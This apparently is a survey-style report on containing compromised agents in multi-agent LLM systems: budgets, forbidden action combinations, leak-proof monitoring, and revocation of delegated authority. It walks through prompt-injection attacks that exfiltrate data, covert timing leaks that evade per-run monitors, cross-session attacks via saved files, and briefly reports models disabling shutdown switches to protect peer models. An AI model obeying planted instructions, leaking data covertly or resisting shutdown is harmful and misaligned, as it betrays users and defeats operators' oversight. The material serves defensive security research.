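Khan's library instead reserves a cautious cost estimate before each call and blocks the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. In its default form, it typically reserved four to six times the real cost, so it may block calls that the operator could afford. The estimate also fails for the many current models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning, since a limit on the visible answer doesn't limit the reasoning. Those providers' own controls on reasoning offer better protection.

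The budgets that matter most for security, such as limits on emails or payments, are the easiest to enforce. The enforcement point can count each action before it happens and refuse any that would exceed the limit.

A shared budget needs an up-to-date count, which conflicts with one advantage of signed tokens, that services can check them offline. As Schrock (2026) points out in a draft for the IETF, *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, a signed token can't enforce a shared budget by itself. A reader's token can show a mail server that the group may send one message, but not whether another reader has already sent it. If each agent has its own share and uses it at only one service, that service can keep the count. A budget that covers several services needs a counter that all of them consult.

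### What existing frameworks limit

Most frameworks have limits, but few of those limits apply to a whole delegation tree. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock, relying mostly on documentation published in 2025. All eight let developers set a maximum number of iterations and a timeout. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partly did. None had a rule for conserving a budget when one agent delegates to others. The comparison doesn't cover caps on depth or on the number of subagents.

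When each agent has its own iteration limit, the total number of iterations allowed grows with the number of agents. With a limit of ten, the 156 agents in the earlier example can run for a total of 1,560 iterations.

Khan found similar gaps in 110 reports from public issue trackers. Users had reported confirmed overspending in 63 of them, and in another 28 the project's maintainers had acknowledged that a control was missing or broken. Retry loops accounted for 27 of the 110 reports and delegation fan-out for 11, although two people who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately on these categories. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common overspending is. They do suggest that a fan-out cap would miss most of the causes, whereas a total budget would limit the spending from nearly all of them.

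Some providers offer a spending limit enforced outside the agent's own software. Khan notes that Amazon Bedrock can cut off service when a session reaches a spending threshold. A compromised agent can't bypass this limit by changing local code. But the threshold can't set a separate budget for each agent in the session or cover spending across several providers.

### Wrong answers spread differently from authority

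The discussion so far covers what an agent can do to the agents below it, but information also travels upwards and sideways. For example, a reader at the bottom of the tree commands no other agents, but it still sends a report that its parent reads.

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how far false or malicious messages spread in networks of different shapes. They made some agents attackers, let all the agents exchange messages for three rounds, and measured the share that gave wrong answers or behaved maliciously. They also tested a defence, G-Safeguard, which represents the agents and their messages as a graph after each round. A neural network uses what each agent and its neighbours have written to estimate which agents are under attack, and the software then cuts those agents' outgoing links.

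The researchers used five models, and averaging the results over all five gives these shares after the third round:

| Network | General-knowledge questions | With G-Safeguard | Exam questions | With G-Safeguard | Attacks through tools | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48% | 29% | 37% | 16% | 37% | 28% |
| Tree | 48% | 31% | 33% | 16% | 41% | 29% |
| Star | 55% | 30% | 36% | 15% | 40% | 21% |
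| Random links | 54% | 29% | 43% | 15% | 32% | 22% |

No network shape was safest in every test. Random links gave the worst result on the exam questions and the best against attacks through tools. A tree was the worst shape against the tool attacks, but not on either set of questions. The number of agents didn't reliably predict the spread either. After three rounds without the defence, 51% of agents were misbehaving in a network of 65, compared with 23% in a network of 80. An operator therefore can't tell from a network's shape or size how far a false message will spread.

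G-Safeguard lowered every average in the table, but not every individual result. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks through tools affected more agents with the defence than without it in all four shapes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents have already gone wrong by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. All five models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Some of the wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes, since about a quarter of the agents answered the general-knowledge questions wrongly before any messages had spread.

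None of these figures measures authority, because an agent that repeats a false answer hasn't gained a new permission. In the smart-home test, a corrupted schedule spread without any agent exceeding its permissions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested the two kinds of spread more directly on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. With only prompt rules as protection, 31% of the attacks sent from one agent to another succeeded. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every observed attempt to use another agent's tools, but 31% of attacks through messages still succeeded.

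Signing the messages reduced that rate to 2.8%, but it would probably protect less against a fully compromised agent. As with DPoP, the software around such an agent will sign the attacker's text like any other. Paul and Nandy assume a weaker attacker, who controls some of the content the agents read but not the agents themselves. They also used models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate among three of them.

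The two kinds of spread can combine. An attacker who controls one agent at the bottom of the 156-agent tree gains control of all 156 if the orchestrator obeys an instruction in that agent's report. A fan-out cap that counts every agent ever started would prevent the orchestrator from launching more, and a shared budget would still limit how many emails the whole group could send. But if the orchestrator were allowed to email an outside address, a single email could carry all 20 suppliers' prices.

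## What can a compromised agent still do inside its limits?

An agent that may read confidential files and may also send email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. Narrow credentials, separate sessions and budgets don't prevent this, since one email is enough. An operator can block some harmful combinations of actions by tracking what the agents have already done. Permission checks can't distinguish other attacks from legitimate work, so the operator has to change what the agent knows or how much others rely on its results.

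The two actions don't have to come from the same agent. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator used one agent to query a staff database and another to send notification emails. They planted an instruction in the public part of the database. When a user with access to private records asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the instruction, fetched employees' social security numbers and told the orchestrator to email them to an outside address. The notification agent then sent them. The access controls worked correctly, because the user was allowed to see the records and the notification agent was allowed to send email. The tests used models from 2025, so they are better evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it would succeed today.

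### Forbidding combinations of actions

Muruaga proposes a rule called composition closure, which forbids certain combinations of actions within a session. Each tool has an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send externally". The enforcement point records, in order, the action types that agents in the delegation chain have used, and the agents can't edit this history. The enforcement point checks every new request against the history and two lists.

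One list contains forbidden pairs of action types, which may not both occur in a session, in either order. If "read" and "send externally" form a pair, no agent in the chain can email an outsider after any of them has read a contract. The other list contains forbidden sequences, which may not occur in order even if other actions come between the steps. For example, an agent could read a document, copy it into a new file and send that file through an internal channel. Those steps might not include a forbidden pair, so Muruaga forbids "read, write, send internally" as a sequence. The contract system couldn't forbid this sequence, because its own legitimate report follows the same steps.

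Muruaga also proves a soundness theorem. Suppose some harmful outcome requires two types of action, and that pair is on the list:

1. Whichever action happens first goes into the history.
2. When an agent requests the other action, the enforcement point finds the first one in the history.
3. The enforcement point refuses the request, so the two actions never both happen in that session.
4. The outcome requires both, so it can't occur.

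The theorem assumes that the list includes at least one necessary pair for every outcome the operator wants to prevent, and that the list stays fixed during the session. It also assumes that the enforcement point handles requests one at a time. Otherwise, a race condition could let one subagent read while another sends.

Before a session starts, however, the declared task can cancel a pair, though not a forbidden sequence. If a user asks an agent to read a proposal and email it to a client, the agent needs both actions, so the system drops that pair and the theorem no longer covers it. Pairs therefore give the weakest protection for agents whose normal work includes sending documents to outsiders.

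### How well the rule worked in tests

One of Muruaga's two main benchmarks, InjecAgent, has 1,054 attacks, of which 544 steal data and the rest do direct harm. The tests used no live model. The software checked whether it would block the attacker's tool call after a prepared history, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100% by definition.

The AgentDojo test used a live model and covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, but Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the first legitimate one.

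| Test | Type of attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, one forbidden pair missing | Data theft | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as changing payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

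The 39.9% figure shows how much depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. A company that forgot one pair would get no warning, because legitimate work would continue as usual. The direct-harm attacks that succeeded needed only one action, which the agent was permitted to take, so there was no combination to forbid.

Composition closure provides most of the protection against sending data out. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check, intent binding, which compares each action with the types of action and resources the user's task needs.

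Eighteen attacks got through in AgentDojo. In 14 of them, the attacker's action had the same type as the user's task. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. Both actions count as "write", which the task already allowed. More detailed types would separate these cases, but someone would have to define them and write rules for them. The other four attacks deleted files, and succeeded because the rules didn't forbid combining "read" and "delete". Forbidding that combination would stop these attacks, but it would also stop an agent from deleting a duplicate file after reading it.

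Giving a tool the wrong type can also defeat the rule. In a third benchmark, 60 of 200 attacks designed to be stealthy succeeded because two tools for exporting data, one of them named DataExfiltrationTool, had the type "write" instead of "send externally".

These results are good evidence that the enforcement works when the list fits the attacks. They are weaker evidence of how complete an ordinary company's list would be, because Muruaga wrote the lists for the test domains. The AgentDojo test also inserted a fixed attack, whereas a real attacker could mix harmful and harmless calls over many turns and learn from each refusal.

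### When the task needs both actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent meant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The task requires reading invoices and sending the auditor a file, so a rule based on types of action can't block the forbidden email without also blocking the one the user wanted.

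Hossain and colleagues' monitor records where each file came from. A new file inherits the origins of everything the agent used to make it, so report.csv remains linked to the raw rows. A file of genuine totals also comes from those rows, so the monitor must also consider how the agent made the file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used to block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

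Another test examined whether people would notice the problem, with 80 volunteers each deciding whether to approve 12 requests. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the steps, they approved 24.2%. They approved 32.5% when the same facts appeared in a chronological log, so most of the improvement came from showing more information, and it is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped further. Human approval is therefore useful as an extra check but unreliable as the last defence, since people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen.

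### Permitted sinks that outsiders can read

An agent may need to post on a public website or comment on public code. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that DelegateGuard, or any other monitor that ignores the content and length of a message, can't stop leaks through such a sink. Their Proposition 1 works like this:

1. Choose a sink that the agent may use and outsiders can read, such as the comments on a public code repository.
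2. The agent asks to post a harmless comment. The monitor checks the request against the agent's grant and allows it.
3. The agent asks to post another comment with a secret in the text and every other detail unchanged.
4. The monitor doesn't examine the text or its length, so the two requests look identical to it. It allowed the harmless comment, so it must allow this one too.
5. An outsider reads the secret.

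The proof keeps the labels the same in both requests. If trusted software labels the data and the labels reliably stay attached, the agent can leak only the kinds of data that its grant lets it send to that sink. An agent also can't leak a secret it never had, so the proposition is a strong argument for keeping secrets away from agents that write in public, even when their permissions are otherwise narrow.

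Tran-Truong and colleagues designed 26 attacks in six families to see how this affects a working system. Two families tried to exceed the agent's grant, by using an outside sink or delegating wider authority. The other four stayed within it, for example by hiding a secret's label or passing the secret to another compromised agent through shared memory. They also ran one legitimate action for each of five office tasks.

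| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Tracking of data labels | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks went through comments on a public code repository, as the proposition predicts. On this measure, it did no better than a fixed list of sinks. It has advantages in other cases, such as when an agent sends the wrong data to a permitted sink.

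The output monitor blocked every message that contained the secret, even when the message was supposed to contain it, such as a contract summary the user had requested. In a separate test of 450 complete workflow runs, it again stopped every leak but let only 20% of the benign tasks finish. DelegateGuard let all of them finish and reduced the leak rate from 73% to 20%. The remaining 20% leak rate reflects the choice of tasks, because one of the five used a public sink. When the researchers replayed the attacks on three more tasks with public sinks, 36 of 84 leaked.

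Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using DelegateGuard everywhere and checking content only at public sinks. They didn't test this combination, but their figures suggest that it would have stopped all 26 attacks without blocking any of the five legitimate actions. The output monitor blocked four of those actions, but all four went to the user or to internal systems, where the combination wouldn't check content. A real content check would be less reliable than the one in the test, which looked for a known marker, because an attacker could reword or encode the secret.

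### Leaks that no single message reveals

Reading an agent's messages doesn't always reveal a leak either. For example, an assistant might be allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. If compromised, it could offer a meeting at 10:00 if the busy period is an ordinary meeting and at 11:00 if it is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so each offer looks harmless, but an attacker who knows the code can tell whether the user has an interview.

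*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. The leak exists only in the difference between the runs. An honest assistant could have made either offer, so the monitor has to allow both.

The researchers also asked nine language models to judge each action in such a leak. Eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three, but sometimes blocked harmless actions too. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight detected the leak every time and the other did in 17 of 30 trials. A company can rarely make this comparison during real work, because it would have to run the assistant again with the same calendar and a different reason for being busy.

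Preventing the leak is easier than detecting it. If the assistant that proposes times sees only which hours are free, its choice can't depend on why the other hours are taken. This could make the assistant less useful, since it would no longer see which appointments are easy to move.

Some gradual leaks are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs of another test by Pandey and colleagues, a calendar agent shared more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable alone. A guard that kept a running total reduced the number of such runs to zero.

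### Attacks split across sessions

Composition closure starts each session with an empty action history. An agent could therefore read a confidential document and save a copy in one session, and an agent in another session could email the copy. Muruaga tested this kind of attack, found that the rules allowed it, and acknowledges this as a limitation. In the contract system, the enforcement point should therefore keep one history for the whole review, even if each reader has a separate context and filesystem.

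*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that travel through saved files. The attacks used malicious skills (skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). One malicious skill made the agent save something harmful during a task, such as a false record that someone had fixed a software problem. In the next session, another made the agent act on the file, although the earlier conversation was gone.

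Across seven models, the attacks succeeded in 46.7% to 77.4% of cases, or 35.6% to 61.1% counting only attacks that worked through the saved file. In about half of all runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. The attacker controlled a skill in both sessions, a considerable advantage over someone who can only plant text in one document.

Liao and colleagues built a defence that tells the agent where a file came from and has a separate reviewer comment on its planned actions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%. But the agent still makes the final decision, so this defence would do little if an attacker fully controlled the agent. To contain a compromised agent, the enforcement point itself would need to keep the record of each file's origin and refuse unsafe actions.

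Giving a monitor the logs from every session may not be enough to catch attacks spread across sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a model that judged each session separately with one that read the full log. On a test set that included attacks visible only across sessions, both detected about half as many attacks as on an easier set. The full log fitted comfortably in the model's context, so missing text doesn't explain the result. A monitor that kept only the 50 most relevant fragments did better. The study was small and used one family of models with unoptimised prompts, so it doesn't justify ruling out full-log monitors without further testing.

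### Several compromised agents

Most of the evidence concerns one compromised agent, or several that don't cooperate. For example, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) allows for multiple malicious agents but assumes they can't collude. That assumption is convenient for an experiment, but it is risky when the same planted text may fool every agent that runs on the same model.

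Two compromised agents can together leak data that neither could leak alone. One might hold secret data while the other has an outside sink. If they can exchange messages or files, the first can pass the data to the second to send out. Composition closure still helps if both agents are in the same session, because their actions go into one history. Muruaga notes that the problem returns when they work in separate sessions.

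DelegateGuard's tests included a compromised agent that left a secret in shared memory for another to forward. This didn't open a new route out, because neither agent could send data anywhere outside the system that its parent couldn't. Likewise, if the agents that might read a hostile contract can't reach any outside address, they can't leak the prices even by working together.

### A compromised orchestrator

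An attacker who controls the orchestrator also commands its subagents and can falsify the final report. The narrower grants further down the chain don't help, so only the first grant, the total budget and any forbidden combinations still limit the damage.

Attackers can reach an orchestrator through its subagents' reports, especially failure reports. Many orchestrators revise their plan after reading one, so a compromised subagent can pretend to fail and suggest a "fix" that serves the attacker. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) replaces these free-text reports with a fixed list of failure conditions, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner receives only the condition and chooses a repair from seven permitted kinds of change. Software then checks the new plan against the original permissions.

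With one recent model, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for an earlier defence and 35.0% with no defence. Mallick and colleagues created the benchmark, and it has only 14 tasks and 14 attack goals, so the ranking is more convincing than the exact rates. In most of the successful attacks, subagents claimed to have succeeded but returned false results, which the fixed list doesn't restrict. Kaer also depends on a trustworthy orchestrator. It makes an orchestrator harder to compromise, but doesn't contain one that an attacker already controls.

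### False results that reach a more powerful agent

A compromised agent can also turn a better-authorised one into a confused deputy. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this depends on the second agent treating the first one's request as legitimate. As a defence, *SARC* (2026) proposes running each tool call with only the permissions that every agent in the call chain has. If reader 14 asks the mailer to send an email, the request fails because the reader can't send email.

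This rule covers an agent's requests but not its influence on other agents' decisions. Suppose reader 14 writes a false summary that leads the orchestrator to send an email. The reader isn't in the call chain for that email, and the orchestrator and the mailer both have permission, so the email goes out.

An independent check can still stop actions that are forbidden whatever the reason for them. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, replaced an agent that reviewed tasks with a program that forged its approval. Without further checks, a more powerful agent carried out every unsafe task. When software also required a signed token and checked the action against a separate policy, it blocked every unsafe task, even though the reviewer was still compromised. If the attacker had the signing key, the token stopped nothing,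 and only the policy check blocked unsafe tasks.

The policy matched the researchers' own safety labels on all 60 tasks, so this result measures enforcement of the policy, not judgment about which actions are safe. A policy that only lists permitted actions and resources wouldn't detect a permitted payment to the wrong supplier.

Results can also become misleading without an attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave agents a note saying that a risky action was authorized but that nobody had verified the authorization. After one model summarized the note and another shortened it for storage, the claim often remained but the warning was lost. Three models acting as safety monitors then approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the warning was intact. These were small, older models, so current ones may do better. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims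 helped some of them, but others still approved risky actions or began to refuse legitimate ones.

Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status as structured data that stays attached to the claim, so the status doesn't depend on a model's summary. In the contract system, this data could show that the "standard" liability term came only from reader 14 and that nobody had checked it. The head of purchasing would then know to read that clause in the original contract before signing.

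## How can one agent be revoked while the others keep working?

After the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, so every customer lost the integration at once. If each agent in the contract system has its own credential, the operator can instead revoke only reader 14's and let the other 19 readers finish. Revocation is harder when two jobs share an agent, because the operator can easily stop agents that still have valid authority or miss agents that no longer do.

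### What an operator can withdraw

| Target | What stops | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Requests that use that token | Reader 14's token turns up in a log file |
| One agent | Everything the agent may do, whoever granted it | Reader 14 obeys the hidden paragraph |
| One delegation | The authority that one parent gave one child | A job no longer needs a helper that other jobs still use |
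| A subtree | An agent and every agent below it | An attacker controls the orchestrator |
| One user's authority | Everything that agents do for that user | The head of purchasing leaves the company |

Revoking a token does little to stop a compromised agent if the identity system then issues it a new one. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from de-provisioning the agent, which permanently removes its identity and permissions.

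Entra, Microsoft's identity service, lets an administrator disable one agent or a whole blueprint, the template for a group of agents. Policies can also temporarily block every agent in a company's directory. Disabling leaves the records in place, so the administrator can reverse it after an investigation. Deleting a blueprint also deletes all its agents, and according to Microsoft the deletion can't be undone after 30 days. Disabling is therefore the better first step when an operator only suspects that an agent is compromised.

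### Why a cascade is exact when each agent has one parent

A cascade revokes the authority of an agent and every agent further down the chain. In MacGuire's xChk, which runs as a live service, deleting an agent starts a search through its children, their children and so on, and revokes them all along with their API keys.

If every agent has one parent, each has exactly one path back to the user. When the operator withdraws the delegation from a parent to a child:

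1. The child's only path used that delegation, so the child loses its authority.
2. Every agent below the child has a path that runs through the child, so it loses its authority too.
3. No other agent's path includes the withdrawn delegation, so the rest keep working.

A cascade stops exactly the agents in steps 1 and 2. It also has to stop descendants that were offline when it ran or that start later. Zhu and Wang's ledger for self-modifying agents does this by checking an agent's whole ancestry whenever the agent acts. A descendant can continue only if an independent source of authority gives it a new grant.

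Databases have similar rules. If a user has passed a privilege on to others, PostgreSQL won't revoke it unless the administrator adds the word CASCADE, which makes an accidental mass revocation less likely. A cascade can only follow delegations that the system has recorded. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE(7)* manual page also notes that before version 16, CASCADE had no effect on role memberships because the database didn't track which ones depended on which others.

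### An agent with two parents

Suppose the company also runs an invoice audit. The review orchestrator and the audit orchestrator both delegate to the same price checker, which delegates to a currency agent that looks up exchange rates. When the contract review ends, the review orchestrator withdraws its delegation to the price checker. A cascade then stops the price checker and the currency agent, so the audit can't continue, even though nobody withdrew its authority.

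Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, call this over-revocation and propose a more precise rule. They treat the agents as points in a graph *G* and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from parent to child. A root is a source of authority that everyone trusts, such as the user. The set reach(*G*) contains every agent that has at least one path from a root. If someone withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should stop are:

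*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

In the example, reach(*G*) contains both orchestrators, the price checker and the currency agent. Without the review's delegation, the price checker and the currency agent still have a path through the audit. Removing that delegation therefore leaves the set unchanged, and no agent stops.

Under this rule, removing *e* stops every agent whose paths from a root all use *e*, while any agent with another path keeps working. The software only has to search the graph twice, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures on the delegations took about half a second, but is needed only when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call.

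The graph should cover one permission at a time. If the review let the price checker read contracts and the audit let it read invoices, the price checker should now lose the contracts and keep the invoices. *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML* (Rissanen and Seitz, 2008) describes a similar case in which one policy grants access to a printer and a web page. If a printer administrator revokes the policy, people lose the printer but can still open the page.

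When one of a shared agent's two parents withdraws, the agent could still finish that parent's jobs under the other parent's authority, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their design, the system must move each unfinished job to the other parent's authority in a single step, but only if that authority is sufficient by itself. Otherwise the job ends, even though the agent keeps working.

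VERA also lets an agent keep running as long as one path survives, but a payment agent might need approval from both purchasing and finance. If finance withdrew, VERA would leave the agent running because purchasing still supports it. Zhu and Wang avoid this by recording each sufficient combination of approvals and letting an agent continue only while at least one combination is complete. The payment agent has one combination, {purchasing, finance}, whereas the price checker has two, {review} and {audit}.

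### Why current permissions aren't enough

A list of what each agent may do today doesn't show what should happen after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2 to export some data. In a second version, the company has also authorised agent 2 directly. The permissions look the same in both versions, but if the company revokes agent 1, agent 2 should lose the right to export in the first version and keep it in the second.

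They prove that *N* agents can have at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different sets of grants that look identical in this way. For the 22 agents in the contract system, that is 2²³¹. Storing the actual grants still takes little space. Each agent has 22 possible parents (the user and the other 21 agents), so a complete record needs 484 yes-or-no entries, or about 61 bytes, per permission.

But the record shouldn't depend on a model's memory. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of histories that required opposite decisions. With the full history, it got both decisions right in 30 of 32 pairs. With only a short summary, it got both right in none, because the two summaries in each pair were identical and no model could have told them apart. In a separate test, a Qwen model proposed eight unauthorized actions in each of two setups. All eight went ahead in the setup that relied on the model's judgment,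 and none did in the setup where software checked them against the record.

### Delegations across two organisations

A cascade can also stop too few agents. Suppose the price checker has only one parent, the review orchestrator, and delegates to a market-data agent at another company. If the operator withdraws the price checker's authority but the cascade covers only agents in the operator's own registry, the market-data agent continues with authority that no longer has a valid source. Liu and colleagues call this under-revocation. Common tools have this limit because an OAuth server revokes only the tokens it issued, and SPIFFE manages credentials within one organisation's domain.

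VERA's rule would stop both agents, but the other company must be able to check the result. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the child's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations its agent has accepted. Without that list, an attacker could leave out a healthy agent's other parent and make the agent look cut off.

The market-data agent keeps its access until the other company receives the notice and acts on it. Liu and colleagues leave delivery of the notice to other systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between organisations.

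### Two revocations at once

If the price checker has both parents again, the result depends on whether the operator considers the withdrawals together:

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents with no path left |
|---|---|
| Review to price checker | None |
| Audit to price checker | None |
| Both | Price checker and currency agent |

Software that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph, then combines the results, would stop no agents in this case. It should remove both delegations before searching for paths, or update the graph after each removal. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 groups of two to four withdrawals on random graphs of 80 agents. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups, and never missed more than five. This mistake is most likely in an emergency, when an operator tries to cut off a compromised agent by withdrawing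 all its delegations.

### What the replays show

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph 20 times each, for 500 traces. They turned the recorded handoffs into signed delegations and calculated what each revocation method would have stopped. In all 320 cases where a shared agent lost one parent but had another, VERA preserved the agent, while a cascade would have revoked it. A cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%.

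These results come from replays of test workflows, not revocations in production. VERA scored perfectly because its own rule was used as the correct answer, so the figures for the cascades are more informative. But those figures rest on 25 distinct cases rather than 500, because the repeated runs behaved the same way. Of the 25 cases, 13 included agents with more than one parent.

The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications to see how common such sharing is elsewhere. In 31 of the graphs, an agent had several parents, which suggests that the problem isn't rare. But an arrow in a workflow graph shows that one step can follow another, which doesn't always mean that one agent has given authority to another.

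### When the agent itself is compromised

VERA's rule would be dangerous if the price checker were following an attacker's instructions. After the operator withdrew the review's delegation, the price checker would keep reading invoices for the attacker under the audit's authority. Liu and colleagues accept that an operator should revoke the whole agent if, for example, someone has stolen its key.

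The right target therefore depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their access. The permissions that the first employee gave colleagues should probably stay, while those from the second should go. They build on an older classification by Hagström and colleagues, which separates three choices:

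- **Dominance:** a weak revocation leaves permissions from other people in place, and a strong one overrides them.
- **Propagation:** a local revocation affects only one recipient, and a global one also affects everyone who received the permission through that recipient.
- **Resilience:** after a non-resilient revocation, someone can grant the permission again. A resilient one blocks new grants until someone lifts it.

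VERA's rule is weak and global, which suits the end of a project. A compromised agent calls for a strong revocation that is also resilient, meaning that it blocks new grants. Without that block, an orchestrator that still needs prices might delegate to the same agent again.

Agents below a compromised one are harder to handle. Suppose the audit orchestrator also delegates directly to the currency agent. If the operator stops the price checker, the currency agent still has valid authority from the orchestrator, but it may have read the attacker's instructions. A full cascade is a sensible precaution here, although it stopped too much when the review ended normally. The operator can then restart the currency agent with a clean context. The operator also needs to check the orchestrators, because they read the price checker's results and a cascade doesn't reach agents above the price checker.

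Even completely revoking one agent may not stop an attacker. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent created from it, in every organisation. The operator would then have to disable the blueprint. If another company published the blueprint, a customer can block the agents locally but must rely on the publisher, which manages the blueprint's credentials, to remove the attacker's credential.

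### Who may order a revocation?

Rissanen and Seitz propose that current administrators may revoke any policy they could have issued themselves, no matter who issued it, but that former administrators may not revoke any policies, including their own. The restriction on former administrators matters for agents because a compromised orchestrator might keep its signing key after the operator revokes its authority, and could otherwise use the key to disable healthy agents.

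A reasonable version for agents would let a parent withdraw only its own delegations, and let only the operator stop an agent for everyone. Siblings could not stop each other, whereas in the OpenClaw test one subagent stopped another. VERA requires a signature from the parent's organisation, and in the replays it rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers. A compromised parent could still get a valid signature, but it could withdraw only its own delegations, so a shared price checker would keep running. With a plain cascade, a compromised review orchestrator could shut down the price checker for the audit as well.

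Strong revocations carry more risk. In an example from Cramer and Casini, a user who can issue them wrongly removes a colleague's access. A manager later takes that power away from the user, but the colleague's access doesn't come back because the system deleted it. Cramer and Casini would instead record the revocation as a separate entry that stops applying when its issuer loses authority. An operator who caught an attacker could then cancel all the attacker's revocations at once by removing the attacker's authority.

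Permission to stop agents shouldn't include permission to control them. Microsoft says that disabling an agent in Entra requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role. Datadog Security Labs warns that someone with this role can take over any blueprint in the organisation. An automatic monitor with the same role would be a valuable target for attackers.

Monitors also make mistakes. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025), a monitor correctly identified the malicious agents in 81% to 82% of cases when the attackers knew how its scoring worked. The test used GPT-4o, an old model, but an error rate close to one in five is too high to revoke agents permanently without a human check.

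An attacker can also exploit a monitor that works correctly. If the attacker hid a paragraph in all 20 contracts telling each reader to request forbidden files, a monitor that counts refused requests might revoke all 20 readers. Each revocation would be justified, and no prices would leak, but the attacker would have stopped the review. With a limit on automatic revocations, a person could step in before the whole job fails, provided the readers stay paused in the meantime.

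Letting agents vote on whom to revoke would be worse. Clulow and Moore's *Suicide for the Common Good* studies this problem in wireless networks with no central authority. Attackers can vote against honest members and invent extra identities to win, and a compromised orchestrator could do the same by starting subagents. Clulow and Moore propose that a member may remove another only by giving up its own place, so an attacker loses one member with each false accusation. This would be a weak deterrent among agents because they cost almost nothing to replace. Clulow and Moore also consider their scheme unnecessary where conclusive proof exists. A company's enforcement point keeps its own log of refused requests, which is much better evidence than one agent's accusation of another.

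The revocation should also happen outside the agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes disabled shutdown switches to protect another model. Confronting a suspected agent isn't safe either, because an agent that accepts a false accusation may delete or roll back correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines this problem.

### What happens to the missing work

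Once reader 14 stops, the orchestrator has 19 summaries and might produce a report that looks complete. The enforcement point should send the orchestrator a fixed status code, like those in Kaer, indicating that the operator has revoked reader 14. The report should then list contract 14 as unread.

If the revocation was a false alarm, a new reader can take over with a new grant, but only if the operator's limits allow for a replacement. For example, a fan-out cap of 21 that counts every agent ever started would allow the 20 readers and the mailer but no replacement. If the contract did compromise reader 14, a person should read the contract instead.

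Revocation also leaves the agent's earlier work in place. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, recommends that designers specify what the system can roll back or repair, and how it verifies the repair. In the contract system, the operator would delete summary 14, rebuild the report from the other 19, and check that nothing from reader 14 remained.

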